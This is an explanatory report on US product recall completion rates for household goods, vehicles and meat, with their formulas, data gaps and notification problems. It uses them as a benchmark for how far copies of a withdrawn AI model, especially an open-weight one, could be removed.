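# Product recall completion rates as a benchmark for withdrawing AI models

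## What a recall is and how its completion is counted

A product recall is an effort to repair, take back, destroy or disable a product that people already have, usually because it has turned out to be dangerous. Makers carry out most recalls themselves while a government regulator monitors them, and regulators in the United States record how far each recall gets. The completion rate is the share of recalled units that the maker has remedied.

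These records also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers may need to withdraw a model after releasing it. A developer can discover that the model has a dangerous ability, or a government can order it off the market. Someone then has to estimate how many of the copies in use will disappear. Recall completion rates are the obvious benchmark, but their usefulness depends partly on how regulators calculate them, which is more complicated than a single percentage suggests.

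A withdrawal only stops further supply of a product, while a recall also covers the units customers already have. A shop that takes a faulty heater off its shelves has withdrawn it, but the heaters it already sold are still in customers' homes. A holder is anyone who has the product, whether a heater or a copy of a model.

Agencies do not all use the words this way. *Managing Adulterated or Misbranded Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products* is a staff directive from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects these foods. It uses "market withdrawal" for lesser faults, such as discoloured meat that falls short of a firm's own standards, and "recall" for meat that is adulterated or misbranded under federal law. If the meat has not yet left the firm's control, the firm does a "stock recovery" instead.

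### From defect to progress report

Recalls follow much the same order whatever the product. Someone finds a defect, and the maker tells the regulator, notifies holders, offers a remedy, and finally reports how many units it has dealt with.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods. In 2020 it had just over 500 staff to cover thousands of kinds of product. Makers, importers and shops must notify it immediately once they have information that reasonably points to a hazardous defect. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes five stages in a defect case. CPSC staff open the case, assess whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard, negotiate a corrective action plan with the firm, monitor how the firm carries it out, and close the case. The length of the first three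 stages affects how long people keep using the product before the firm acts. The remedy is a repair, a replacement or a refund, and the firm should report its progress every month.

Vehicle recalls follow stricter rules, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The maker files a document that identifies the vehicles, the safety problem and the plan for a free remedy. Within 60 days of that filing, it must write to owners by first-class mail. A message sent to a known buyer, rather than broadcast to the public, is called a direct notice. If the replacement part does not exist yet, owners get an interim letter and then a second one when it does. The maker then reports the number of vehicles it has remedied every quarter for eight quarters, then once a year for three years.

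Meat recalls work differently because shops don't have an address for everyone who bought the meat. A plant that learns it has shipped adulterated or misbranded product must tell the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) within 24 hours. A committee of agency staff should then normally recommend a recall if the evidence shows a breach of the law and some of the product is still in commerce. These recalls are voluntary, but if the firm refuses, FSIS can detain any product it finds and ask the Department of Justice to seize it. If the firm agrees, it notifies its business customers, who pass the message down the supply chain. FSIS issues a press release for the more serious classes of hazard, but shoppers have to come across the news themselves.

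### How far down the chain

Units of a recalled product sit at four distribution levels: manufacturer, distributor, retailer and consumer. Meat regulators divide the distribution chain slightly differently. *The USDA's Authority to Recall Meat and Poultry Products* (Brougher, 2011) describes recalls that reach down to one of four levels: wholesalers; hotels, restaurants and institutions; shops; or households. A household-level recall also covers every level above it.

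The level matters because unsold stock is easier to recover than products in people's homes. Suppose a firm recalls 10,000 lamps that could start a fire, of which 6,000 are still in warehouses and shops and 4,000 are in people's homes. The firm recovers all 6,000 unsold lamps, and one buyer in ten returns a lamp. The completion rate is 64% (6,400 of 10,000), even though 90% of the lamps in people's homes have not been returned. If the defect had been found a year later, after every lamp had been sold, the same response from buyers would have given a rate of 10%.

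Much of what FSIS calls a meat recall is, in practice, a withdrawal with a public warning. FSIS does not count product as "in commerce" if it is only in people's homes, so when none is left in shops, its committee should not recommend a recall and considers a public health alert instead. When inspectors check whether a recall worked, they check the businesses that received the meat.

### Three ways of dividing

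CPSC calls its completion rate the correction rate:

*correction rate = units corrected ÷ units recalled*

It covers all four distribution levels together, and a unit counts as corrected when its holder has used the remedy that the firm offered.

NHTSA's formula takes some vehicles out of the bottom line:

*completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)*

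NHTSA's numerator also includes vehicles that a dealer inspected and found not to need the repair, and vehicles returned to inventory. If a maker recalls 1,000 cars, fixes 600 and learns that 100 have been scrapped, CPSC's method would give 60%, while NHTSA's gives 67% because it leaves the scrapped cars out of the total. The difference is reasonable enough, since a scrapped car is no longer dangerous, but it means that completion rates for vehicles and household goods are not directly comparable.

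NHTSA takes each recall's completion rate from the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available, or records 100% if the recall reached that sooner. It ignores later reports because some makers continue reporting for much longer than others and would otherwise appear to have higher completion rates. The figure therefore excludes repairs made after the fifth quarter. It also doesn't reflect how long owners waited for the part before the remedy became available.

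For meat the usual measure is the recovery rate:

*recovery rate = pounds recovered ÷ pounds recalled*

*Exploring Meat and Poultry Recall Data for Policy Lessons*, by Teratanavat, Hooker and Salin, similarly defines the recovery rate as the proportion of product retrieved. FSIS records the pounds but has not always calculated the rate. An earlier GAO audit, *Food Safety* (2004), found that neither FSIS nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other food, calculated recovery rates, so the auditors calculated them from the agencies' databases. They could do this for only 86 of FDA's 153 recalls, because staff had often omitted a figure or entered the amounts shipped and recovered in different units, such as cases and cans.

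Any of these rates can be averaged over many recalls, and the result depends on the method of averaging. NHTSA gives an example from Fiat Chrysler, which in 2020 ran one recall of roughly 700 vehicles and fixed all of them, and another of roughly 3,000 and fixed 86%. The plain average of the two rates is 93%. Weighted by the number of vehicles, the average is 89%, because about 3,280 of the 3,700 vehicles (700 plus 2,580) were fixed. NHTSA publishes the weighted average, which is the right choice for estimating the chance that a recalled car on the road has been repaired. The plain average measures how well a typical recall goes, and it counts a small recall as much as a large one.

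GAO's 2004 audit used both methods, so its percentages are not all calculated the same way. To track meat recoveries from year to year, the auditors divided total pounds recovered by total pounds recalled. They then averaged the rates of individual recalls for 2003.

### What the numbers leave out

GAO's main criticism of the correction rate, in 2020, was that it undercounts corrections for cheap products. If a firm recalls a toy that came free with a fast food meal and offers a replacement, a parent who hears about the recall may just throw the toy away. This achieves the recall's purpose by removing the hazard, but CPSC still counts the toy as uncorrected because the parent didn't use the firm's remedy. The size of the undercount is unknown because people who throw a toy away don't report it. It is presumably large for party favours and close to zero for a £500 pram.

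The rate is also an incomplete measure of success as CPSC defines it. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* defines effectiveness by results such as mitigating the hazard, telling consumers about the problem and encouraging them to act. A count of refunds and repairs only partly measures the first of these. GAO suggested that CPSC also track how many direct notices firms send and how many people engage with recall posts on social media. These figures would help explain why a recall is going badly, but someone who has watched a video about a dangerous heater may still be using it.

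Meat recalls have a worse version of the same problem. FSIS says buyers have probably eaten or thrown away much of the unrecovered meat, and the recovery rate counts these opposite outcomes the same way. Brougher reports that FSIS officials have repeatedly rejected pounds recovered as a reliable measure, preferring to ask whether illnesses have stopped and whether product has stopped moving through the supply chain. Both FSIS and FDA had nonetheless told GAO that recovery was an important indicator of a successful recall.

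FSIS judges a recall by checking a sample of the businesses that received the meat. For a recall in the most serious class, with a reported illness and between 10,001 and 35,000 such businesses, inspectors check 800, and the recall fails if more than one still has the product available to consumers. If the same recall involved no illness, outbreak or deliveries to schools, they would check 315, and it would fail if more than five still had the product available. The checks test whether someone could still buy the product. They don't use a completion rate, so staff can close a case without knowing how many pounds came back.

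The recalling firm nearly always does the counting. USDA's *Recall Case Archive* (2012) lists recoveries under "Quantity Reported Recovered by Establishment", with entries from 11,416 pounds of ready-to-eat meat and poultry down to zero for a recall of supermarket soup. NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify the number of vehicles that makers report as remedied. It also cannot verify the vehicles that makers deduct from the total, and these deductions raise the rate too. Makers report vehicles whose owners they could not reach, for instance because the letter came back, in the same group as exported, stolen and scrapped vehicles. If the unreachable owners' vehicles are also deducted, as the allowance for "other legitimate reasons" seems to permit, losing track of an owner raises the rate. In the example of 1,000 cars, another 100 unreachable owners would lift the rate from 67% to 75% without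 any extra repairs.

CPSC's figures depend on the monthly progress reports, and many firms don't file them all. GAO found that, among defect recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, about 61% of firms had filed more than three-quarters of their required reports, and a quarter had filed fewer than half. One report covered ten months. CPSC officials told the auditors that a late report usually brings the totals up to date, so the final count may still be accurate, but a recall can stall for most of a year before anyone at the agency notices.

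CPSC staff make fewer than nine checks per recall on average, and a check can be one shop visit, one phone call or one look at a website. The checks do not reliably go to the worst cases. GAO found that a recall of 317,282 units with 27 reported injuries got no checks, while a recall of 25,602 units in the same hazard class with no injuries got 25.

A recovery rate can exceed 100%. In December 2003 a cow in Washington State tested positive for mad cow disease, and the slaughterhouse recalled 10,410 pounds of beef. By then, a processor had removed the identification tags from the 23 suspect carcasses and mixed the carcasses with 20 others, and firms further down the supply chain mixed the meat again. Customers returned or destroyed more than 64,000 pounds. The formula gives a recovery rate of over 600%, but GAO reported that the department could not tell how much of the original 10,410 pounds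 had been recovered.

### Weights, copies and derivatives

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A fairly small model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users receive only its output over the internet. Unless a copy has been stolen or licensed to another company, everyone loses access as soon as the provider switches the model off, and there are no holders to notify. Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore nearly the same as recalling it.

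The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, often on a model-hosting website such as Hugging Face. Deleting the page later stops new downloads from that page, much as clearing one shop's shelves stops sales there. Copies that people have already downloaded still work as before.

Copying a model also costs almost nothing, and the person who copies it keeps the original. An engineer can download the file once, load it onto fifty machines at work, leave another copy in a backup and upload it to a second platform, where strangers download it again, but the developer sees only the first download. A car maker knows how many cars it built, and the number on the road can only fall after a recall, whereas copies of a model can keep multiplying after its withdrawal. Nobody knows the total number of copies, which is the denominator in all three formulas.

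Many of these copies are derivatives, models that someone has made from another model's weights by training it further on new material, merging it with other models or compressing it. Compressing those 7 billion weights to half a byte each shrinks the file from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The smaller file behaves much like the original, but a search for the original file would miss it. Merging blends the weights of several models into one, roughly as the processors did with the beef. Someone further down the chain cannot easily pick out the recalled part, and more product is now under suspicion than the developer ever released.

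## Completion rates recorded for household goods, vehicles and food

Makers rarely repair or get back everything they recall. In US records, car makers fix about 61% of recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter after a remedy becomes available. Meat firms that recover anything typically recover 29% of the recalled weight. For children's products that families already own, the best recent estimate of the completion rate is 22%. Many of the records are incomplete, so it matters which recalls each percentage covers.

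### Household goods

The highest official completion rate for household goods in general is 65%. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) describes the analysis, which CPSC staff presented at a workshop in July 2017. The staff examined 865 closed defect cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016 and found that firms had corrected 65% of the recalled units. Some CPSC documents give 2013 rather than 2014 as the first fiscal year of the data. The cases are about a decade old, and no newer analysis has turned up that splits household goods in general by distribution level.

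The 65% covers every distribution level, including stock that had never left a warehouse. CPSC put the rate for units already with consumers at 6%, or 50% where firms contacted buyers directly. If firms corrected every unsold unit and 6% of the sold ones, about 63% of all recalled units must have been unsold for the overall rate to reach 65%. If firms missed some of the unsold stock, the unsold share must have been higher still. This calculation assumes that CPSC weighted both rates by units. Most of the products behind the 65% had therefore probably never reached a consumer.

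An open-weight model has no equivalent of that warehouse stock, because every downloaded copy is already with a holder. The consumer-level rates are therefore the relevant comparison.

CPSC's yearly figures are lower than 65%. The agency has used the correction rate as its main measure of recall effectiveness since fiscal 2017, and its performance report for 2020 gives the rate for all consumer product recalls as 41% in 2017, 17.4% in 2018, 21.4% in 2019 and 32.6% in 2020. The 2020 rate exceeded the agency's target of 25%, though about two-thirds of recalled units went uncorrected.

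A change in the mix of recalls is a likelier explanation for the drop of more than half in the completion rate between 2017 and 2018 than a change in how buyers responded. A single recall of several million cheap items, nearly all of them already sold, can lower the rate for a whole year. The number of products recalled also varies widely from year to year. GAO gives about 20 million units for the 259 voluntary recalls of fiscal 2019. Axios' *Injuries from recalled products reach 8-year high* (2025) reports that the US Public Interest Research Group's Education Fund, a consumer advocacy organisation, counted 305 recalls of more than 83 million products for 2024 and linked those products to 869 injuries and at least 15 deaths.

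The 65% and the yearly rates also cover different recalls. The 865 cases all involved defects, where CPSC has to show that the product is hazardous, while the yearly rates also include products that break a mandatory standard, such as toys with too much lead. All 865 cases were also closed. CPSC closes a case only when it decides that the firm has adequately carried out its plan, so the 865 exclude recalls that are still falling short.

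Results after 2020 are hard to find. CPSC's *FY 2025 Operating Plan* (2025) set a target of 43% for what it now calls the "recall response rate". If firms reached that target on as many recalled products as in 2024, about 47 million would remain uncorrected.

The fiscal 2025 highlights in CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026) do not include a recall response rate. Most of them concern the agency's own activity. For example, in 97.4% of its more serious cases, staff accepted the firm's plan or started a public warning within 90 days of their preliminary finding, up from 93% the year before. CPSC also counted more than 19 million engagements with its social media posts. The agency scheduled its full results for March 2026 and a new strategic plan for that spring, with new measures to follow, so the yearly series may not continue in the same form.

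Staff cuts could also make the figures less reliable. Former CPSC staff feared that more than a year of cuts had left the agency weaker than ever, according to a 2026 Consumer Reports investigation, *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. CPSC's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed closing the agency and moving its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, with far less money and fewer staff. Consumer Reports opposed the plan in *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*.

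Having fewer staff would affect measurement because staff have to chase firms for their monthly progress reports. The 2025 operating plan called for staff to send 95% of overdue notices within 21 days of noticing that a report was late, which is close to the kind of tracking GAO had asked for. If nobody sends those notices, the recorded rate for a recall stays at whatever the firm last reported. That is a reason to expect worse data, but it doesn't prove the data have worsened. CPSC still plans to monitor recalls. Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan* quotes "post-recall monitoring" as part of the agency's strategy and lists firms that break their corrective action plans among its enforcement priorities.

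### Children's products

The best recent evidence on recalls of products already in people's homes comes from Kids In Danger, a US nonprofit that campaigns for safer children's products. Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar founded it in 1998 after their 16-month-old son, Danny, died in a portable crib that had already been recalled.

For *Recall Reality* (2024), Kids In Danger used freedom of information law to request CPSC's progress reports on children's products recalled in 2022. Of the responses to its 96 requests, 34 were usable, meaning that they covered at least nine months and their numbers added up. In those 34 recalls, firms had corrected an average of 46% of all recalled units and 22% of units held by consumers. (*Recall Reality* gives the overall figure as 43% elsewhere, but the 22% is consistent.) Results ranged from 100% for a brand of baby bottle to 0% for some children's pyjamas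 and a toy skateboard ramp.

So the pattern from the 865 older cases shows up again. Counting the stock held by manufacturers, distributors and shops roughly doubles the rate.

The other 62 requests are a bigger problem than the small discrepancy. CPSC sent less than nine months of data for 31 of them and redacted the data for 23. The data for four more contained errors, two had no data, and two were still in progress. Most of the redactions result from section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires CPSC to consult a manufacturer before releasing information about its product. Recalls by firms that used this provision averaged 4.7 times as many units per product as the recalls with usable data. One of them covered 2.2 million baby rockers and has no public figures, while a recall of 84 baby mirrors has 17 months of reports.

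Kids In Danger presumes that the hidden recalls went badly. It may be right, but the average for all 96 recalls could be anywhere from about 8%, if the other 62 recovered nothing from consumers, to about 72%, if they recovered everything. Neither extreme is plausible. The 22% is an estimate only for firms that file reasonably complete reports and let the public see them.

The group also concludes that the remaining 78% of products are still with consumers, along with the hazard, but that figure is better read as an upper limit on what is still in use. Some parents will have thrown the product away, as with GAO's free toy. Because babies outgrow things quickly, some of the uncorrected products were probably already in a landfill or an attic when the recall began. Others will have been resold. In fiscal 2020 CPSC staff contacted about 8,900 online sellers who were offering banned or recalled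 products, and by CPSC's count this kept about 18,500 units from being resold.

An ABC News investigation from about a decade ago found that the government considered recovering 20% of recalled products a "good" result, and that the rate was sometimes as low as 5%. These figures are close to the 6% from CPSC and the 22% from Kids In Danger, although the three sources cover different products and probably average their rates differently.

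Readers can now try to calculate a more recent figure from the data firms have filed on recalls since August 2022, which CPSC offers for download on its *Monthly Progress Reports* page. Kids In Danger examined the database and found 58 products from 2022, eight of which had no data. The spreadsheets didn't show how many months each entry covered, so a recall with one month of reports looked the same as one with eighteen.

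### Vehicles

Vehicles have the best data. In its 2025 report, NHTSA analysed 3,297 recalls of cars and other light vehicles that began between 2010 and 2022, covering about 336 million vehicles, with each vehicle counted once per recall. The major makers had remedied 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter. Yearly rates ranged from 52% for recalls that began in 2015 to 69% for those that began in 2022.

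At a 61% completion rate, up to about 130 million vehicle recall repairs were still undone after five quarters. The actual number is somewhat lower because the 61% rate excludes scrapped and exported vehicles.

The completion rates of 61% for vehicles and 65% for household goods are not directly comparable. Unsold stock probably accounts for most of the household figure, whereas most recalled vehicles are already on the road, so their makers had to persuade millions of owners to book an appointment and bring the car in. The fairest comparison would be 61% for vehicles against somewhere between 6% and 22% for household goods, which means vehicle recalls do several times better. Even that comparison slightly favors vehicles because of the scrapped cars.

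The rates also vary a great deal from maker to maker and from year to year. These are the percentages of recalled vehicles that seven large makers had remedied by the fifth quarter, by the year in which the recall began:

| Maker | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 77.1 | 56.9 | 47.0 | 83.6 | 29.5 |
| Ford | 65.9 | 58.3 | 49.8 | 35.5 | 62.6 |
| General Motors | 77.7 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 39.6 | 62.6 |
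| Honda | 79.8 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 82.9 | 48.6 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 61.3 | 24.5 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Subaru | 81.5 | 80.9 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 82.2 |
| Toyota | 69.2 | 63.4 | 69.9 | 57.4 | 90.3 |

Over the five years together, Subaru's completion rate averaged above 80% and BMW's 49%, compared with 62.1% for all the major makers combined. These averages don't rank how hard each company tries, because the rates change faster than companies do. Mercedes-Benz went from 24.5% to 90.3% in a single year, and BMW fell from 83.6% to 29.5%. Even Subaru reached only 29% on its recalls from 2015.

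The set of recalls changes, and recalls vary widely in size. More than a quarter covered fewer than 600 vehicles, while another quarter covered more than 59,000, and the largest covered over 5 million. Because NHTSA weights by vehicles, one big recall can largely determine a maker's completion rate for the year. If a company repairs every car in ten recalls of 600 vehicles, then 30% of the cars in a recall of a million, its rate for the year is 30.4%, although ten of its eleven recalls reached 100%. The huge Takata air bag recall affected several makers' averages in this way.

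NHTSA declines to conclude that any maker performs better than another. It doesn't know the owners' income or location, how dangerous they thought the defect was, or what the repair would have cost them if they'd had to pay. Some makers also had more recalls that involved older vehicles or delayed parts.

The agency built a statistical model to predict completion rates from the maker, the age of the oldest vehicle and the delay before the remedy became available. Its predictions came within 10 percentage points of the true rate for about 61% of the recalls, and for 65% of those by major makers. (The match with the 61% completion rate is a coincidence.) The model is useful for spotting recalls that are falling behind, but even with 13 years of data, the best any regulator has, it was off by more than 10 points in over a third of cases. An average completion rate is therefore a weak forecast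 for any one recall, which limits its use to someone planning the withdrawal of a single AI model.

Completion rates are also published late. NHTSA processed 1,000 recalls in 2023, covering more than 39 million vehicles and items of equipment, but the 2025 report leaves out recalls from 2023 and 2024 because they hadn't yet reached their fifth quarter.

### Meat and poultry

The public record of meat recalls is long, but a lot is missing from it. *Twenty-two years of U.S. meat and poultry product recalls*, from the Stasiewicz Food Safety Laboratory at the University of Illinois, is the most comprehensive study found. It covers every record in the FSIS archive from 1994 to 2015, a total of 1,515 recalls and 690 million pounds of product. About 71% of the recalls were in the most serious class, where the hazard had a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. The three most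 common reasons were *Listeria*, allergens missing from the label, and dangerous strains of *E. coli*.

The archive recorded the amount recovered for only 944 of the 1,515 recalls, so this data doesn't show the outcome of the other 571, more than a third of the total. In 110 of the 944, or 12%, the firm recovered nothing. For the other 834, the median recovery was 29% of the product. Including the 110 recalls that recovered nothing would make the median a little lower.

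The median is a sensible choice because recall sizes vary so widely. The average recall on a logarithmic scale was about 6,800 pounds, with a standard deviation of roughly a factor of 17, so about two-thirds of recalls fell between 400 and 115,000 pounds. The largest was 140 million pounds, a fifth of all the meat recalled in 22 years. A rate weighted by pounds would depend heavily on that recall and a few others. The pounds-weighted recovery for *E. coli* recalls between 2000 and 2012 was about 33%.

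These data end in 2015, so they do not reflect any improvements firms have since made in tracing their products.

Individual entries in such records can be unreliable. In 2002, for example, the poultry company Pilgrim's Pride recalled 27.4 million pounds of deli poultry meat from a plant in Franconia, Pennsylvania, because of possible *Listeria* contamination. It recovered more than 5.5 million pounds, or about 20%, but FSIS ended the recall several months later and declared it effective.

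FSIS can still judge a recall effective when only 20% of the product is recovered, because it relies on its checks on businesses rather than the pounds recovered. But the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reviewed the paperwork for those checks and found discrepancies in 389 of 582 forms, Just Food reported, so the evidence meant to offset the recall's low recovery rate was also flawed. The auditors blamed a "careless approach" by compliance officers and their supervisors. FSIS responded that it had since strengthened its checks and set clearer lines of authority.

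### What partial recovery achieved

A recall that recovers a third of the meat can still prevent a good deal of illness, and two studies have tried to estimate how much.

*Factors associated with recovery of meat products following recalls* (Seys, Sampedro and Hedberg, 2016) summarises the researchers' earlier estimate that recalls of beef contaminated with *E. coli* O157, a strain that can cause kidney failure, averted 287 reportable illnesses between 2005 and 2012. Most people with food poisoning are never diagnosed, so official counts include only a fraction of cases. Adjusting for this raised the estimate to about 7,500.

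The second, *Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination* (2017), estimates how many illnesses recalls prevented. Recalls from 2003 to 2012 of products already linked to illnesses prevented an estimated 19,000 further illnesses. Recalls from 2000 to 2012 of products not linked to any illnesses, usually because a test caught the contamination first, prevented about 8,300. Both figures include the adjustment for undiagnosed cases.

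The *Salmonella* researchers began with how many people fell ill for each pound of contaminated meat that people ate. They then applied that rate to the pounds that the firm got back:

*illnesses averted = (illnesses that occurred ÷ pounds eaten) × pounds recovered*

If a firm recalls 100,000 pounds of food and recovers 30,000, people eat the other 70,000. If 14 of them fall ill, that is one illness for every 5,000 pounds. At that rate, the recall averted the 6 illnesses that the recovered 30,000 pounds would have caused. The researchers didn't know these quantities exactly, so they ran a simulation that drew random values from a PERT distribution, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value.

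The method works only if the recovered meat is as contaminated as the meat people ate, but bacteria are rarely spread evenly through a plant's output. For example, a plant might recall a week of production to be safe when only Monday's meat was contaminated. Monday's meat shipped first, so people have already eaten it, and the firm recovers only clean meat from Thursday and Friday. The formula would still give 6 averted illnesses, although the recall averted none.

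Other errors make the estimate too low. If families in the example threw away 20,000 of the 70,000 pounds after seeing the news, the 14 illnesses came from only 50,000 pounds, and the true rate per pound was higher. At that rate, the recovered meat would have caused about 8 illnesses instead of 6, and the discarded meat would have caused between 5 and 6 more, which the estimate leaves out.

Firms also report the pounds recovered themselves. In the *E. coli* data, firms reported recovering more than 100% of the product in nine recalls, and Seys and colleagues capped these figures at 100% in their study of recovery rates. They called for better reporting and for such cases to be investigated.

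The adjustment for undiagnosed illness has the largest effect on the totals. It multiplies the *E. coli* estimate by about 26, from 287 to 7,500, so any error in the multiplier causes a proportional error in the result. The *Salmonella* estimate of 8,300 is the weakest of the three. Nobody had linked an illness to those recalls, so the estimate also depends on an illness rate taken from other recalls, where the meat may have been more heavily contaminated.

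Even if the estimates are accurate, the recalls prevented only a small share of illnesses. The *E. coli* figure works out at roughly 940 illnesses prevented a year. Seys and colleagues cite an estimate of 176,000 foodborne illnesses a year in the US from O157 and related strains, in all foods, so the recalls prevented about half of one per cent of the total. They still look worthwhile, since several thousand people avoided a nasty and sometimes fatal disease, but they aren't the main thing protecting the public.

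Recovering 30% of contaminated meat removes roughly 30% of the danger, if the contamination is even, because each pound does its harm separately. Someone who eats a contaminated burger doesn't make the burgers in other people's freezers more dangerous, and once the meat is eaten it is gone.

Deleting 30% of the copies of an AI model would remove 30% of the danger only if the people who deleted their copies were as likely to misuse the model as those who kept them, and if nobody could get a new copy. The first condition is the same even-contamination assumption, and it seems less plausible here because a person who means to misuse a model has good reason to ignore a request to delete it. The second holds for a burger that someone has thrown away, but a file that other people still have can be copied again in minutes.

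## Reaching the holders and getting them to act

A recall can break down at several points. The maker has to know who has the product, and its message has to reach them. The holders then have to recognise the product as theirs, decide to act, and find the remedy available when they ask for it. Some drop out at every step, so the completion rate is roughly five shares multiplied together:

*completion rate ≈ known × reached × recognised × acted × remedied*

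Each figure is a share of the people left after the step before it. Suppose 1,000 families own a recalled high chair. The firm has addresses for 400 of them, and its letter reaches 300. Of these, 270 check the model number and see that their chair is part of the recall, 135 ask for the repair kit, and 120 receive one. The completion rate is 12%. A clearer letter that let all 300 families recognise the chair would raise the rate only to 13%, while it would double if the firm had addresses for 800 families.

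The multiplication gives only an approximate forecast, because the steps affect each other. People who register a product are probably also keener to get it repaired, so a firm that tracks down those who didn't register should expect a weaker response from them.

A press release needs no addresses, so the separate shares for holders known and holders reached can be replaced by one, the share of holders who come across the news. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), a staff report to Congress, divides the process into twelve steps taken from a general model of persuasion. One step is remembering the message later, which matters if someone hears about a recall on the car radio and the product is at home.

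For units in consumers' hands, CPSC reports a completion rate of 50% in recalls where firms could contact 95% of buyers directly, and 6% in recalls that relied on press releases. The first rate implies that about 53% of contacted buyers went through with the remedy (50 ÷ 95). If people who saw a press release were equally likely to do so, press releases reached about 11% of holders (6 ÷ 0.53).

The assumption of equal willingness is shaky, because products recalled by direct notice differ from those recalled by press release. Firms tend to know their buyers when the product is expensive or when they sold it directly, and price itself has a large effect on recall rates. CPSC's 2012 report cites a British review from 2000, in which products costing less than £10 usually had recall rates below 10% and more expensive ones had rates of 44% to 51%. That gap is almost as wide as the one between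 press releases and direct notice, so price may explain some of the effect attributed to direct notice. If buyers who saw a press release were only half as willing to act as those notified directly, the press releases must have reached about 23% of holders.

### Knowing who has the product

Most firms can identify only a few of their customers. The CPSC staff studied 32 recalls of cribs and strollers from fiscal 2010 and 2011, covering more than 13 million units. These products cost $188 on average and their buyers had small children to protect, so conditions for a recall were about as favourable as they get. Firms still tried to contact only about 467,000 customers directly, under 4% of the units sold, although one firm contacted every customer. The staff also give figures of 7% by mail and 5% by telephone, which are presumably higher because they average the recalls without weighting them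 by size.

On average, firms in the study corrected 15% of the units. The staff then estimated that only 6.3 million of the 13 million units were still in use, because children outgrow a crib in about two years and a stroller in three, though families pass some of them on. This adjustment raised the average correction rate to 20%.

Public announcements did reach some people. Firms received about 1.2 million inquiries, including more than 450,000 at 15 firms that reported no direct notices. Inquiries averaged 18% of units sold, close to the 15% that firms corrected. The comparison is loose, since some people ask twice and others ask about a product they don't own, but it suggests that most people who contacted the firm got the repair and that most holders in these recalls never made contact.

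Few buyers return the registration cards that makers can use to build a customer list. One office furniture maker told CPSC that about 9% of its buyers had returned theirs. A rule change for child car seats gives a better idea of what registration can do. In 1993 NHTSA began requiring makers to include a postage-paid registration form with every new seat. Registration rose from 3% to an average of 27% in 1996–2000, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%.

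Those four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how registered and unregistered owners behaved, if each group responded at the same rate before and after the change:

*0.03 × registered rate + 0.97 × unregistered rate = 13.8%*

*0.27 × registered rate + 0.73 × unregistered rate = 21.5%*

Solving for the two completion rates gives about 45% for registered owners and 13% for unregistered ones. This comparison is fairer than CPSC's 50% and 6% because both periods involve the same kind of product at similar prices. Direct notice still does better, by a factor of three or four instead of eight. Even that may overstate the effect of direct notice, since parents who send in a form are likely to be more careful than parents who don't, and child seats may have changed in other ways during the 1990s.

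Customer lists also go out of date. Between 2010 and 2011, 11.6% of Americans moved house, as did 18% of children aged one to four, the age group whose families have cribs. CPSC's report estimates that about 37% of cribs and 27% of strollers are second-hand or handed down. A registration card identifies the first buyer, who may have given the product away years ago.

Businesses' lists can be just as bad. In January 2008 the Humane Society released a video of workers at the meat company Hallmark/Westland abusing cattle too ill to stand. Such animals carry a higher risk of disease, and Hallmark had been slaughtering some of them without telling the inspectors. Hallmark recalled two years of production, more than 143 million pounds of beef. FSIS then compiled a list of 9,502 businesses that might have received the meat and picked about 200 to check.

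The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of the Recall by Hallmark/Westland Meat Packaging Company* (2009) found that 83 of the 203 businesses FSIS contacted were no use for judging the recall. Of these, 66 had never bought the beef, 12 didn't trade in meat (one was a bakery), and 5 had closed. The master list also contained 480 duplicates.

The list was poor because some distributors couldn't say which customers had received which product. Their records were paper receipts and ledgers, or files in software too old for current computers. One kept its bills of sale in a box at the back of a warehouse. FSIS took their entire customer lists instead of waiting for them to sort through the paperwork. This was sensible for warning people quickly, but it made the list a bad basis for a statistical sample because it included customers who hadn't received the beef.

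Inspectors found no business still offering the beef, and FSIS declared the recall effective with 51.7 million pounds recovered, about 36% of the amount recalled. The Inspector General objected that the sample couldn't support that conclusion. The objection is fair, although the 120 relevant checks are some evidence that few businesses were still selling the beef. If 3% of the businesses that had actually received it were still selling it, a random sample of 120 would have missed all of them less than 3% of the time.

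A list of people who downloaded an AI model, where one exists, would have the faults of both the crib registrations and the beef list. It would include people who have since deleted the model and leave out those who got a copy from a colleague.

### Hearing about a recall and doing nothing

Surveys about food recalls show that reaching people is only part of the problem. The International Food Information Council's *Americans' Perceptions of Food Recalls* (2025) surveyed 1,001 US adults in June 2025, and 75% remembered hearing about a food recall recently. Among those, 48% had first heard about it from the news, 15% from social media and only 7% from the food company. The 75% may be slightly high, because 5% of people also remembered a recall of marshmallows, which were on the survey's list of foods but had not recently been recalled.

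Far fewer people act on recalls than hear about them. *Consumer responses to food recalls* (Hallman, Cuite and Hooker, 2009) reports a 2008 telephone survey of a random sample of American adults. About 60% said they had ever looked for recalled food at home, and 10% said they had ever found any. More than one in ten said they had eaten food they thought had been recalled, though it isn't clear that all of them knew at the time. Most people thought recalls were important and saved lives, but many considered them relevant only to other people.

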